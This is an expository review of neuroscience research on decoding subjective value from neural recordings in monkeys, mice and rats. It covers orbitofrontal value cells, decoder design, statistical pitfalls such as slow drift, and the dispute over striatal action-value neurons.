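# Decoding value from neural activity and showing that the brain uses it

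## What does it mean to decode value, and what would it mean for the brain to use it?

Subjective value is how much an option is worth to whoever is choosing. Economists have used the idea since the eighteenth century to explain choices that have no correct answer, such as whether to have ice cream or cake. Around the year 2000, neuroscientists began to look for it in the activity of single neurons, and they found it in many parts of the brain. Decoding value means using a statistical model, fitted to recorded neural activity, to predict how much an animal or person values the options on offer. Researchers can often do this in monkeys, mice and people. They have most often studied the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes.

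Successful decoding shows that an outside observer can estimate value from the recording, but not that the brain uses the same activity. Causal use means that the activity changes later processing or behaviour because it carries value. Neurons with no part in a choice may still vary with the value of the options, and a decoder would work on them too.

### Measuring value from choices

Nobody can observe subjective value directly. Measuring it requires a choice in which the chooser trades one good against another, as Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) explain in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*. For example, someone who is indifferent between one scoop of chocolate ice cream and two scoops of vanilla values the two options equally.

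Experimenters do this with monkeys and juice. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, by Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa, a monkey sees two sets of coloured squares on a monitor and chooses one by moving its eyes to that side. The colour shows the type of juice and the number of squares shows the amount. Juice A is the one the monkey prefers when the amounts are equal. The amounts vary across the nearly 600 trials in an average session, and the experimenters plot how often the monkey chooses B against the ratio of B to A on offer.

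The plot is an S-shaped curve. Suppose that the monkey nearly always takes one drop of A over one drop of B, nearly always takes six drops of B over one of A, and splits its choices evenly when the offer is one of A against three of B. Two options that an animal chooses equally often have, by definition, the same subjective value (*Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* states the rule in those terms), so this monkey values A at 3B. To find the point of indifference from noisy data, Shi and colleagues fit the curve

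P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A)),

where q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. Indifference therefore falls where the expression in brackets is zero, and the relative value of the two juices is ρ = exp(−a₀/a₁). In the example ρ is 3. The other quantity of interest, a₁, is the steepness of the curve, and a steeper curve means more consistent choices. Once ρ is known, every offer has a place on one scale: two drops of A are worth six of B. This last step assumes that value grows in proportion to amount, which is reasonable for a few drops of juice and a thirsty monkey.

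Economists have known since the 1930s that explaining choices by values is circular, because choices are supposed to follow from values but are also the only measure of them. Standard economic theory is therefore limited to the claim that people choose *as if* they computed values. Shi and colleagues think neural recordings can solve this problem, since firing rates that increase linearly with behaviourally defined value are good evidence that the brain does compute something like value.

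When monkeys choose between two juices offered one after the other, they tend to favour the second. The second juice may be worth more to them because of its position, or its value may be unchanged and the comparison may favour it. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these explanations. In the recordings, the cells that carry the value of each offer showed no trace of the bias, so the researchers concluded that it arose in the comparison. That conclusion holds only if the monkey compares the values carried by those particular cells, so the argument already assumes that the brain makes some causal use of them.

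### Three groups of cells

The cells in question come from an earlier experiment. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, recorded from the OFC while monkeys chose between juices, and they sorted the responsive neurons into three groups. Offer value cells follow the value of one of the two juices, whether or not the animal goes on to choose it. Chosen value cells follow the value of whichever juice it chooses. Chosen juice cells have a high rate for one juice and a low rate for the other, regardless of amount. Three invented trials, for a monkey that values A at 3B, show how the variables come apart (values are in drops of B):

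| Offer | Likely choice | Offer value A | Offer value B | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A or 2B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 1A or 6B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 | B |
| 3A or 6B | A | 9 | 6 | 9 | A |

A cell that encodes offer value B should fire equally on the last two trials, although the monkey makes opposite choices on them. A chosen value cell should fire more on the last trial than on the one before it.

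According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, these three variables explained the population's activity better than the many others the experimenters tried, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between them. The signal was tied to the juice, regardless of whether A was on the left or the right or which way the eyes had to move. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found matching groups of cells, but with a code that depends on where the offers are in space.

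Researchers disagree about how cleanly the cells fall into groups. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, reanalysed recordings from mice using a method that allows one neuron to encode several variables, and found that about half of the neurons encoded two or more. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, found that cells in monkeys track the value of whichever attribute the animal is attending to, independently of the option's other attributes.

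Still, the original three groups have shaped most of the thinking about this region. Offer values are the input to a decision, and the chosen juice and its value are the output. Since both are found in this region, the natural guess is that the decision happens there too. In the working model of Shi and colleagues, offer value cells feed a circuit of chosen juice and chosen value cells, which compares the values and passes the outcome on to areas that plan the movement. This is a sensible guess, but many other circuits could contain the same variables.

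### Encoding models and decoders

There are two ways to connect value with activity in a recording. An encoding model predicts activity from value. For a single neuron the simplest version is

r = β₀ + β₁V + noise,

where r is the firing rate, V the value and β₁ the number of extra spikes per second for each extra unit of value. Some value cells have a negative β₁ and fire less as value rises. Real analyses put in several variables at once; Livi and colleagues used seven, including the values of the two offers and the side that the mouse chose.

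A decoder runs the other way and predicts value from activity. The standard linear decoder is

estimated value = w·r + b,

where r is now a list of the firing rates of all the recorded neurons, w is a list of weights, one for each neuron, and b is a constant. The decoder multiplies each rate by its weight and adds up the results. A computer picks the weights that give the smallest errors on one part of the data, the training trials, and the experimenter then tests the decoder on trials that the computer has not seen. The second step is essential. With a hundred neurons and eighty trials there are almost always weights that reproduce the training values exactly, even when the activity is pure noise, and only the held-out trials expose this.

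It also matters how much the held-out trials differ from the training trials. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe a decoder that tells one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. It would succeed on new recordings from the retina, where nothing corresponds to "cat", because the two pictures look different. Showing that a region separates cats from dogs requires testing the decoder on new cats and new dogs. Similarly, a value decoder trained on only a few displays may be recognising the displays, so a better test uses offers that were left out of training entirely.

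For all the difference in direction, a good encoding model and a good decoder establish the same basic fact, that activity and value are statistically dependent. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, express it as a fraction they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s).

Here s is the feature of interest, in this case value. Its entropy, H(s), measures how uncertain an observer is about value before seeing the activity, and the mutual information, I(s; r), measures how much of that uncertainty the activity removes. Sensitivity is 0 if the activity provides no information about value and 1 if it determines value exactly. The formula does not include any other neurons.

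Linear decoders are attractive for studying whether the brain uses value because a neuron, to a first approximation, also adds up weighted inputs. If a linear decoder succeeds, a neuron that receives enough of the same activity could extract value in one step. Neither the decoder's success nor its weights show whether any neuron does so. Suppose one cell's firing rate is value plus a random fluctuation, and a second cell carries only the same fluctuation. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first and recovers value perfectly, so it gives a large weight to a cell that by itself has no information about value. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against reading such weights as a map of where the information is.

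Offer value cells in the OFC adapt to the range of values on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that when the range doubles, the slope of a cell's response halves. A decoder with fixed weights, fitted while offers of juice B ran from zero to five drops, would therefore underestimate values by about half once offers ran from zero to ten. But changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences between juices, and the paper concludes that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. So if choices do depend on these cells, the brain reads them differently from a decoder with fixed weights.

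### Five claims about a value signal

A statement such as "the OFC encodes value" can mean several things, and papers often slide from one to another. At least five claims need separate evidence:

- Value information is present in the region, so that an observer can predict value from its activity better than chance.
- The region computes value, from ingredients such as flavour, amount and thirst that arrive from elsewhere.
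- Other neurons read the signal, and their activity would be different without it.
- The signal affects choice: with the same offers but a different signal, the animal would sometimes choose differently.
- The signal affects something else, such as learning, attention or movement vigour (how fast and how forcefully the animal moves).

Decoding is direct evidence that neural activity contains information about value, but not for any of the claims further down the list. Some philosophers argue that decoding is a poor guide even to what the activity represents.

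A brain region can carry a value signal without computing it, because it can receive the value from another region. Whether the OFC computes value is still an open question. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) states that it is unknown where the brain first computes offer values. The experimenters examined the gustatory cortex, a taste area and a likely source of judgements about juice, and found neurons there that encode the flavour, quantity and value of the juice the monkey chose.

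A region's value signal can affect choice even if the region only relays value computed elsewhere, but other neurons must read the signal. Those neurons may also use it for something that doesn't affect the present choice. Definitions of use differ on whether this counts. For Pohl and colleagues, a signal is functional if it makes information available to other cognitive processes. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) uses a narrower definition, under which the signal must cause a behavioural response. A value signal that served only to update memories could meet the broader definition long before it affected behaviour.

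Value signals may have uses other than choice. Padoa-Schioppa, whose work did much to establish value coding in the OFC, raised this possibility about the 2006 findings. In *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, by Bhandari (2020), he recalled that "value signals can guide all sorts of behaviors, not just choice", and named learning, emotion, attention and aspects of motor control. An animal that has just drunk some juice needs to know how good it was in order to choose better next time, and a signal used for this learning would look much like one used for the current choice. Researchers need special designs to separate the two, such as the two-step task, in which the first choice leads only with some probability to the stage where the animal may win a reward.

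### Three causal arrangements

Suppose that activity in a region rises and falls with value, and that the animal's choices also follow value. At least three arrangements would produce this pattern.

The value signal may cause the choice. In that case, information about the offers reaches the region, the region's activity comes to reflect their value, and other neurons compare the values and select an option. Changing the region's activity would then change the choice.

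Another area might instead compute the values and send them both to the neurons that decide and to the region under the electrode. Activity in the recorded region could then match the choice arbitrarily closely without contributing to it. Pohl and colleagues include a case like this in their diagram of the problem, an area where activity only spills over from another.

The remaining possibility is that the signal is a copy of the decision's outcome, sent back after the choice to regions that monitor behaviour or prepare for the reward. This could explain chosen value and chosen juice cells, because their signals depend on the decision. It is a less likely explanation for offer value cells, which track a juice's value even when the monkey turns that juice down, because a report of the choice alone would not include that value. A shared source could easily explain offer value cells.

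Brains can also mix these arrangements. Cortical areas send signals back and forth, and a region may lie on only one of several routes from offers to choice. Its activity may then affect the choice only slightly, or only under some conditions.

Experimenters have three main ways to tell the arrangements apart. Recording can test whether a region carries value, when the signal appears, and whether its random fluctuations correlate with choices when the offers stay the same. Silencing temporarily suppresses a region with a drug, or with light if its neurons have been genetically modified. It can test whether choices depend on the region's activity, but it also removes everything else the region carries. Stimulation can test whether extra activity at a chosen moment shifts choices in the direction the value code predicts.

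## Where in the brain can value be decoded?

Researchers have found signals related to value or reward in most of the brain regions they have examined, including areas that mainly deal with smell, movement or vision, so there is no single obvious place to look for the comparison between options. Some of these experiments vary how good the expected reward is, which is necessary for detecting a value signal. Others only compare receiving a reward with not receiving one, so they can't show that a region carries value.

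### Prefrontal cortex and amygdala in monkeys

Regions are easiest to compare when the animals do the same task in every recording. In *Autocorrelation structure at rest predicts value correlates of single neurons*, Cavanagh, Wallis and colleagues (2016) analysed recordings from monkeys that were weighing rewards against costs. The recordings included 310 neurons from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the outer side of the frontal lobe), 333 from the anterior cingulate cortex (on its inner side) and 214 from the OFC. For each neuron, they calculated how much of the variation in firing rate the value of the chosen option explained beyond the other variables in their model.

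While the monkeys were choosing, chosen value explained about the same amount of activity, on average, in all three areas. But when the reward arrived, it explained clearly more in the OFC than in the other two. Within the OFC, the chosen-value signal persisted most strongly in neurons whose firing rate changed slowly while the monkey was at rest. Cavanagh and colleagues suggest that these neurons help link a choice to its result, which learning requires.

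At the time of choice, a circuit that helps make the decision may carry a chosen value signal only as a by-product. In many models of decision-making, a circuit gathers evidence until one option wins, and it settles faster on some trials than on others. Because this speed is related to the values on offer, the circuit's activity correlates with chosen value while the decision is forming, although no part of the model is designed to signal that value.

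Value signals also occur outside the cortex. The amygdala is a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, and Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, tested whether its neurons follow a monkey's own preferences. The continuity axiom is an assumption of economic theory. Suppose that a monkey prefers A to B and B to C. According to the axiom, there is some probability p at which the monkey is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise:

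p·A + (1 − p)·C ~ B,

where ~ stands for indifference. The probability measures where B lies between the other two. If p is 0.9, B is nearly as good as A.

The same calculation works for a neuron, whose indifference point is the probability at which it responds equally to the gamble and to B. Grabenhorst and colleagues recorded 233 amygdala neurons in two macaques that were choosing between options with different probabilities and amounts of juice. When the first option appeared, 28 neurons responded to both its probability and its amount. In 16 of the 28, the neuron's indifference points rose and fell with the monkey's across different pairs of options. The average difference between the neurons' indifference points and the monkeys' was close to zero (0.008), but the standard deviation was 0.29, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1, so any one measurement from a neuron could be far from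 the monkey's indifference point.

This is still better evidence for subjective value than a firing rate that merely increases with the amount of juice. In a separate test, the monkeys accepted gambles that gave less juice on average than the sure alternative, so their preferences did not simply follow the expected amount. Recordings from a task without choices reflected the same preferences, since the average response to a gamble did not differ significantly from the response to a sure amount that the monkey liked equally. But in that task only 10 of 156 neurons responded to both probability and amount, while 27 responded to probability and 39 to amount. The neurons may combine the two mainly when the monkey has to choose, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

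### Cue value across the mouse cortex

Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues recorded 5,332 neurons in five mice for *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex* (2023). The neurons were in prefrontal, motor and olfactory cortex and in the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex. On each trial, a mouse smelled one of six odours and sometimes received sugar water two and a half seconds later. Two odours always led to sugar water, two did half the time and two never did. The mice made no choices, but they licked more before the reward was due when it was more likely.

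This licking is a problem because a neuron that controls the tongue will seem to follow value. Ottenheimer and colleagues fitted each neuron's activity with a model that included odours, licks and rewards, and removed one at a time to see how much worse the fit became. By this test, 24% of the neurons responded to odours, 11% to licking and 16% to both. Lick neurons were most common in a part of the motor cortex that controls licking, and odour neurons were most common in the olfactory cortex and the OFC.

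Ottenheimer and colleagues then tested which of 153 possible patterns of response to the six odours best fitted each neuron that responded only to odours. For 14% of these neurons, the best fit was a pattern in which activity was proportional to the probability of reward. An even spread would have given each pattern less than 1%. They called this 14% value cells. Another 35% had a pattern that was only similar to value, such as responding to just one of the two odours that always led to a reward. With fewer odours, the researchers could easily have mistaken many of this second group for value cells.

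The value cells were in every region, and were only slightly more common in prefrontal cortex than in motor and olfactory cortex. The researchers trained a decoder on five of the odours and used it to predict the value of the sixth. Values ran from 0 for odours that never led to a reward to 1 for odours that always did. For an odour with a value of 1, a prediction between 0.75 and 1.25 counted as correct. A decoder that had only learned to recognise odours could not place a new one on this scale. Decoders using value cells did better than decoders using other odour neurons, so value cells seem to carry something that odours of equal value have in common.

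This result is less impressive than it sounds because of how the cells were selected. A neuron qualified as a value cell if its responses to all six odours, including the one left out of the decoder's training, fitted the value scale. Selection also affects the comparison between regions. Decoding was about equally accurate in every region, but the researchers used the same small number of value cells from each. The similar accuracy therefore shows that value cells are alike in different regions, but not that the regions contain the same amount of information about value.

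Reward probability was also the only thing that made one odour better than another. Motivation, arousal and movement vigour may all rise with it, and Ottenheimer and colleagues suggest that a uniform value signal could hide regional differences in how neurons respond to these other factors. About 5% of the odour neurons also reflected recent rewards, as the licking did. These neurons were more common in prefrontal cortex, a difference that may matter for behaviour.

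### Reward in the visual cortex

Reward affects even areas that specialise in vision. *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) used public recordings of 54,039 units (each one roughly a neuron) from six visual areas in 54 mice. The mice watched a series of images and earned water by licking when the image changed. The researchers first looked for units whose activity around the reward was consistent across trials. They then compared rewarded trials with unrewarded ones, in which the mouse either missed the change or saw it in a later replay of the same images, when no water was available.

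About a fifth of the units (11,032) differed in the same direction in both comparisons. Of these, 7,229 were less active on rewarded trials. These suppressed units made up 86% of the reward-related units in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, but only 51% in the anteromedial area, at the other end of the visual hierarchy.

The images also changed on the unrewarded trials, so vision alone cannot explain these differences. Licking might explain them, because the mice licked on rewarded trials but not when they missed a change or watched the replay. The comparisons are also only between reward and no reward, not between better and worse rewards.

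### A map of the whole mouse brain

Most recordings come from regions that experimenters already suspected were important. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience laboratories, tried to avoid this by placing electrodes on a grid across one side of the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of 621,733 neurons in 279 areas, from 139 mice that twelve laboratories trained on the same task. This number includes signals that mix several neurons. Of the total, 75,708 were well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses cover 201 regions that had enough of them.

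In the task, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong one led to a burst of noise and a short wait. The drop was always the same size, so the task involved reward but did not vary its value.

The side of the patch had the most limited effect. In the first tenth of a second after the patch appeared, the activity of only 0.5% of neurons differed between left and right, after controlling for the other variables. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, the activity of 4% of neurons differed with the upcoming choice, and many of these neurons were in the midbrain and hindbrain. After the outcome, decoders could distinguish correct from incorrect trials in nearly every region, with almost perfect accuracy in many.

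Movement could be decoded nearly as widely. Decoders could predict the speed of the wheel from activity in 163 of the 201 regions, and part of the OFC was among the cortical areas where they did best. In most regions, the activity of more than half of the neurons correlated with movements of the nose, paws, pupils or tongue. These movements complicate the result for reward, since a mouse that receives water also licks. During rewards, activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second, in step with the licking, and Meshulam and colleagues think that movement contributed more to this rhythmic activity than reward did. Their experiment could not separate the two, so they suggest comparing neural activity during the same licking movements when the mouse is thirsty and when it has had enough to drink.

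Meshulam and colleagues also conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behaviour. Recordings can't show this, because some of the regions on the map may contribute nothing to the task. The researchers note in their introduction that, in other experiments, silencing regions with decision-related activity has sometimes had little effect on behaviour.

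### A learned expectation about where to look

In the same task, the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time for blocks of 20 to 100 trials, and then the favoured side switched without warning. On some trials the patch was invisible, and the mice could only guess. They were correct on 58.7% of these trials, which shows that they had formed an expectation, called a prior, about which side was favoured in the current block.

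In the companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the prior from activity before the patch appeared. They calculated the best estimate that a mouse could have made from earlier trials and trained decoders to predict it. Because the prior and the recordings both change slowly, they can match by chance, a problem that also affects the dispute over neurons said to encode the value of actions. The researchers therefore generated 1,000 artificial sequences of trials for each session, and counted a session as significant only if the decoder predicted the real prior better than it predicted 95% of the artificial priors.

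When Findling and colleagues combined the sessions, they found the prior in 73 of 242 regions (30.2%), compared with about 12 expected by chance. When they added imaging data and corrected for the number of regions tested, they found it in 58 regions (24.0%). They summarise this as at least 20 to 30% of brain regions. These include the OFC, the primary visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. Posture did not fully explain the result. In 38% of the sessions with usable video, the researchers could predict the prior from the mouse's body position and movements, but neural activity still predicted what remained after they subtracted this prediction.

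A prior about the location of a stimulus is the probability that the patch will appear on a particular side. It is not a value, since the water is worth the same on both sides. But the two are easy to confuse in this task, because on trials with an invisible patch the prior also determines which turn of the wheel is more likely to earn water.

The finding is relevant to value because it shows how widely an abstract variable can spread through the brain. As with value, the question is whether the brain uses the decoded signals. On trials with an invisible patch, the decoded prior predicted which way the mice would turn. That would happen if the mice relied on these signals, but also if the history of recent trials affected their choices and the recorded activity separately.

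### Value decoders for brain-machine interfaces

A decoder can be useful whether or not the brain uses the signal. Brain-machine interfaces usually read signals about movement, for example to let a paralysed person control a robotic arm. In *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025) propose that such devices could also read what a person wants. They tested the idea on existing recordings from the OFC of two monkeys, which covered 23 sessions with an average of about 28 neurons each. The monkeys had looked at two pictures, each worth between one and five drops of juice, and then pressed a lever to choose one.

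The decoder used 600 milliseconds of activity from around the time the monkey looked at the second picture. It predicted the choice correctly more than 70% of the time on average, and did better than chance even when both pictures were worth the same number of drops. An engineer could use these predictions to build a device that helps people get what they want. The device could work even if the OFC only received a copy of a decision made elsewhere, as long as the copy arrived in time.

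### Why are there so many value signals?

Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, consider three explanations for why multiple regions have value signals. The regions may all do the same calculation, value may modify other functions, or the regions may belong to different decision systems. Each explanation has different consequences for an experiment that silences one region.

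If several regions do the same calculation, the others can compensate when one is silenced. Suppose that n regions each carry the value with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and that the brain averages them. The noise in the average is σ/√n, and silencing one region raises it to σ/√(n − 1). That is an increase of 41% with two regions, but only about 5% with ten. In a juice experiment, silencing one region would make the monkey's choices slightly less consistent but wouldn't change the relative value of the juices. Ottenheimer and colleagues similarly argue that disrupting one part of the prefrontal cortex is less likely to abolish a signal that is widely distributed.

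Stott and Redish think redundancy is unlikely, because value signals differ subtly between regions and occur in areas with other well-known functions. Ottenheimer and colleagues found value cells that looked much the same across regions, which is more consistent with redundancy. But Cavanagh and colleagues found that signals from different regions can look alike at one point in a trial and differ at another, so similarity in a single task is weak evidence that regions do the same thing.

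Value may instead modify something that a region already does. For example, neurons that detect a visual target respond more strongly when the target is worth more, which could help the animal pay attention to it. Silencing such a region should impair its main function. A mouse with a silenced visual area should have trouble seeing faint images, but its preference between two juices should be unchanged as long as it can tell which juice is which. If pictures stand for the juices, the experiment needs a separate test of vision, because a mouse that can't see the pictures could appear not to value the juices.

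The remaining possibility is that the brain has several decision systems, which calculate value differently and guide decisions in different situations. Silencing a region should then affect some decisions but not others, so a negative result in one task would not rule out an effect in another. Stott and Redish cite studies of rats with brain damage in which the OFC mattered only when the rewards differed in kind, such as in flavour, while the ventral striatum (the lower part of the striatum) mattered whenever the rats compared values. Timing also suggests that the two regions have different roles. In Stott and Redish's own recordings from rats, information about the expected reward appeared in the ventral striatum before it appeared in the OFC. Another group found a similar order in monkeys, recording from a prefrontal area next to the OFC instead of the OFC itself. The earlier signal may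 not be the source of the later one, however, since both could come from a third region.

A value signal may also contribute nothing to the current choice. Stott and Redish note that regions are often active in tasks that do not depend on them. Neurons in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, mark an animal's location even in tasks that the animal can do without a hippocampus. Silencing a region with an unused value signal should not change choices, but silencing one of many redundant copies should barely change them either, so silencing a single region cannot distinguish the two cases. Silencing several regions together could, because choices should become much less consistent if the signals are redundant copies and should not change if the brain uses none of them.

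## Could a decoded value signal be something other than value?

A decoder trained to predict value will work on any neural activity that changes along with value, including activity that reflects something else. For example, an animal that expects a good reward is also more alert, moves differently and leans towards one of the options. Even a neuron with no connection to the task can seem to follow value if both happen to change slowly. Better statistics can rule out some of these explanations, but ruling out others requires a different experiment.

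### Slow drift

In many learning experiments, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, such as turning left or right. Each action earns a reward with some probability, which stays the same for a block of trials and then changes. The animal's estimate of the reward from an action, called its action value, rises gradually after rewards and falls gradually after unrewarded trials. Neurons' firing rates also drift over minutes, for example because the animal becomes tired or less thirsty. Two series that both change slowly will often rise together by chance.

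Standard significance tests treat every trial as independent evidence, which is wrong when both series drift. The relevant quantity is autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and the same series some number of trials later. Suppose that two unrelated series have autocorrelations of a and b from one trial to the next, and that the correlation fades by the same factor with every further trial. For judging whether the series are related, N trials are then worth only about

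N_eff = N(1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent trials.

With 400 trials and an autocorrelation of 0.95 in both series, the product ab is about 0.90 and N_eff is about 20, so accidental correlations between the series have a standard deviation of about 1/√20, or 0.22. A test that assumes 400 independent trials uses a standard deviation of 1/√400, or 0.05, and treats any correlation beyond ±0.098 as significant at the 5% level. Because 0.098 is less than half of the true standard deviation, the test gives a false positive about 66% of the time. Running more trials does not lower this rate, because the threshold shrinks as fast as the standard deviation of the accidental correlations.

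Spike counts are noisy, so their autocorrelation is usually much lower than 0.95. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, found an average of 0.19 between consecutive trials in rats. If that correlation faded quickly over later trials, the false positive rate in the example would be only about 10%. But suppose a fifth of a neuron's variance is slow drift with an autocorrelation of 0.95, and the rest is independent noise. The autocorrelation between consecutive trials is still 0.19, but the false positive rate is about 37%, because the small correlations at long lags add up. A reviewer of the paper observed that the autocorrelation in its data hardly declined over five trials, so the second case may be closer to the truth.

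Drift causes false positives only if both series drift. When the offers vary at random from trial to trial, b is zero and N_eff equals N. Experiments in which monkeys choose between randomly varying amounts of juice are therefore much less prone to these false positives than experiments on learning.

### Action values in unrelated recordings

Many studies have reported that neurons in the striatum encode action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested whether drift could produce the same results. They simulated an animal that learns the value Q of each action by the rule

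Q(t + 1) = Q(t) + α[R(t) − Q(t)],

where R(t) is 1 if trial t brought a reward and 0 if it did not, and α, the learning rate, was 0.1. The rule changes only the value of the action that the animal has just chosen. In the standard analysis, researchers fit this rule to an animal's choices, calculate both action values on every trial, and look for neurons whose spike counts correlate significantly with exactly one of them.

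The standard analysis correctly identified 42% of simulated neurons that encoded an action value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then applied it to simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk, changing by a small random amount on each trial regardless of the task. It also classified 42% of these as action-value neurons.

They got similar results when they paired the simulated action values with real neurons recorded in unrelated experiments, from the motor cortex of a monkey doing another task and the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats hearing tones. The analysis classified 36% of the motor neurons and 23% of the auditory neurons as representing action values, when chance would give just under 10%. Published studies of the striatum had reported 10 to 40%. Doubling the number of blocks made no difference, and neither of two corrections that earlier researchers had used for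 drift solved the problem.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with action values from its own session and from sessions on other days. A neuron that encodes action value should follow the values from its own session more closely, whereas a neuron whose activity merely drifts should follow both about equally well. They applied this test to existing recordings of 214 neurons from the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum, and the neighbouring ventral pallidum. The standard analysis had found action values in 32% of the recordings. The new test found them in 3.6%, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

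The stricter test also misses more real action-value neurons. In the simulations it recognised only 29% of them, compared with 42% for the standard analysis, and a reviewer of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein objected to the high rate of misses. This loss of sensitivity is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 32% to 3.6%, although the simulations used a more lenient threshold. The choice of recordings is a more serious limitation. The researchers who made them had already reported little coding of action value in these areas, and the raw data from the dorsal striatum, where other groups had reported more, were not public. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude only that the claim about the striatum is unproven.

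### A reply with stricter tests

Shin and colleagues, who had published some of the disputed findings, replied by reanalysing recordings from eight brain areas, including the OFC, the hippocampus and three parts of the striatum. The recordings came from 27 rats that chose between the two arms of a maze for water.

They first tried several tests on simulated neurons that were unrelated to the rats' choices but about as autocorrelated from trial to trial as the real ones. A conventional test found action values in more than 10% of these neurons, and four other tests found them in about 5%, the expected false-positive rate. Two of the four replace the behaviour, one with values from other sessions, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had done, and the other with simulated sessions from a learning model fitted to the same rat, much like the artificial sequences that Findling and colleagues used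 for priors. The other two replace the neural data. They break a neuron's spike counts down into slow and fast waves, keep the size of each wave and shift its timing at random, so the resulting series drifts as much as the original but at different moments.

On the real recordings, three of the four tests found significantly more action-value neurons than chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The test that used other sessions found fewer, but still significantly more than chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum, the OFC and the hippocampus. Around the time of the outcome, all four tests found chosen-value signals in all eight areas.

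The test with other sessions may have been too strict for this task. Blocks always lasted about 40 trials, and the better arm changed sides at every switch. Values in one session therefore tended to match those in another, or to be their mirror image, so a neuron that really tracked value would also have correlated with values from other sessions.

There are also reasons to think that the other tests were too lenient. Shin and colleagues tried to simulate neurons with the same autocorrelation as real ones at longer lags, but failed. They suspect that real neurons drift on many time scales at once. The tests have therefore given the right rate of false positives only for simpler drift than real neurons show. The learning model used to simulate sessions also leaves out slow changes that recur every day, such as a rat losing interest as it drinks. Shin and colleagues suggest this is one reason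 the test using simulated sessions found somewhat more neurons than the test using other real sessions, in which the rats would also have lost interest.

Drift alone is unlikely to explain the action-value signals in the OFC, because they held up under the strictest test. Their prevalence is less certain, because the measured proportions depend on the test.

### Value or a tendency to choose

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's second objection would apply even if firing rates never drifted. An animal can learn to choose well without calculating the value of any action, by becoming more likely to repeat an action after a reward and less likely after a failure. This way it learns a policy, meaning a probability of choosing each action. Since animals mostly choose the better option, policy correlates with value.

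In one simulation, an animal learned a policy directly, and its neurons encoded its probability of choosing one of the actions. The standard analysis wrongly classified 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons. A neuron that follows policy should correlate with both action values, positively with one and negatively with the other. But spike counts are noisy, so often only one correlation reaches significance, and the analysis treats the other as if it were zero. Including the animal's actual choice in the regression only reduced the misclassified share to 36%.

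Their solution uses the sum and the difference of the two action values, which are uncorrelated as long as both values vary equally. Policy depends on the difference, while the sum reflects state value, or how good the animal's situation is overall. A neuron that encodes one action value should correlate with both the sum and the difference. In simulations of an experiment that mixed the reward probabilities at random, 32% of true action-value neurons passed the tests for both correlations, compared with 5% of policy neurons.

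Shin and colleagues looked for both signals in their recordings. Depending on the area, 26 to 63% of the action-value neurons also correlated with the sum and 13 to 43% with the difference. In all eight areas of the rat brain the sum had the stronger influence, so these neurons do not encode policy alone. But the value of one action is half of the sum plus half of the difference:

Q₁ = ½(Q₁ + Q₂) + ½(Q₁ − Q₂).

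A neuron that mixes state value and policy in equal parts will look exactly like an action-value neuron in a linear analysis. For this reason, one reviewer of Shin and colleagues' paper thought it formally impossible to say which of these variables a neuron represents. Another reviewer rejected the distinction, because a neuron that responds less to one option when the other is better may be encoding relative value.

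A different experiment could do more than another analysis. One of the reviewers of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggested looking for pairs of offers that an animal chooses between in the same proportions although their values differ. Suppose that an animal chooses according to the ratio of the values:

| Value of A | Value of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% |
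| 4 | 4 | 50% |

A neuron that encodes the value of A should respond twice as strongly to the first pair as to the other two. A policy neuron should respond equally to the first two pairs and differently to the third.

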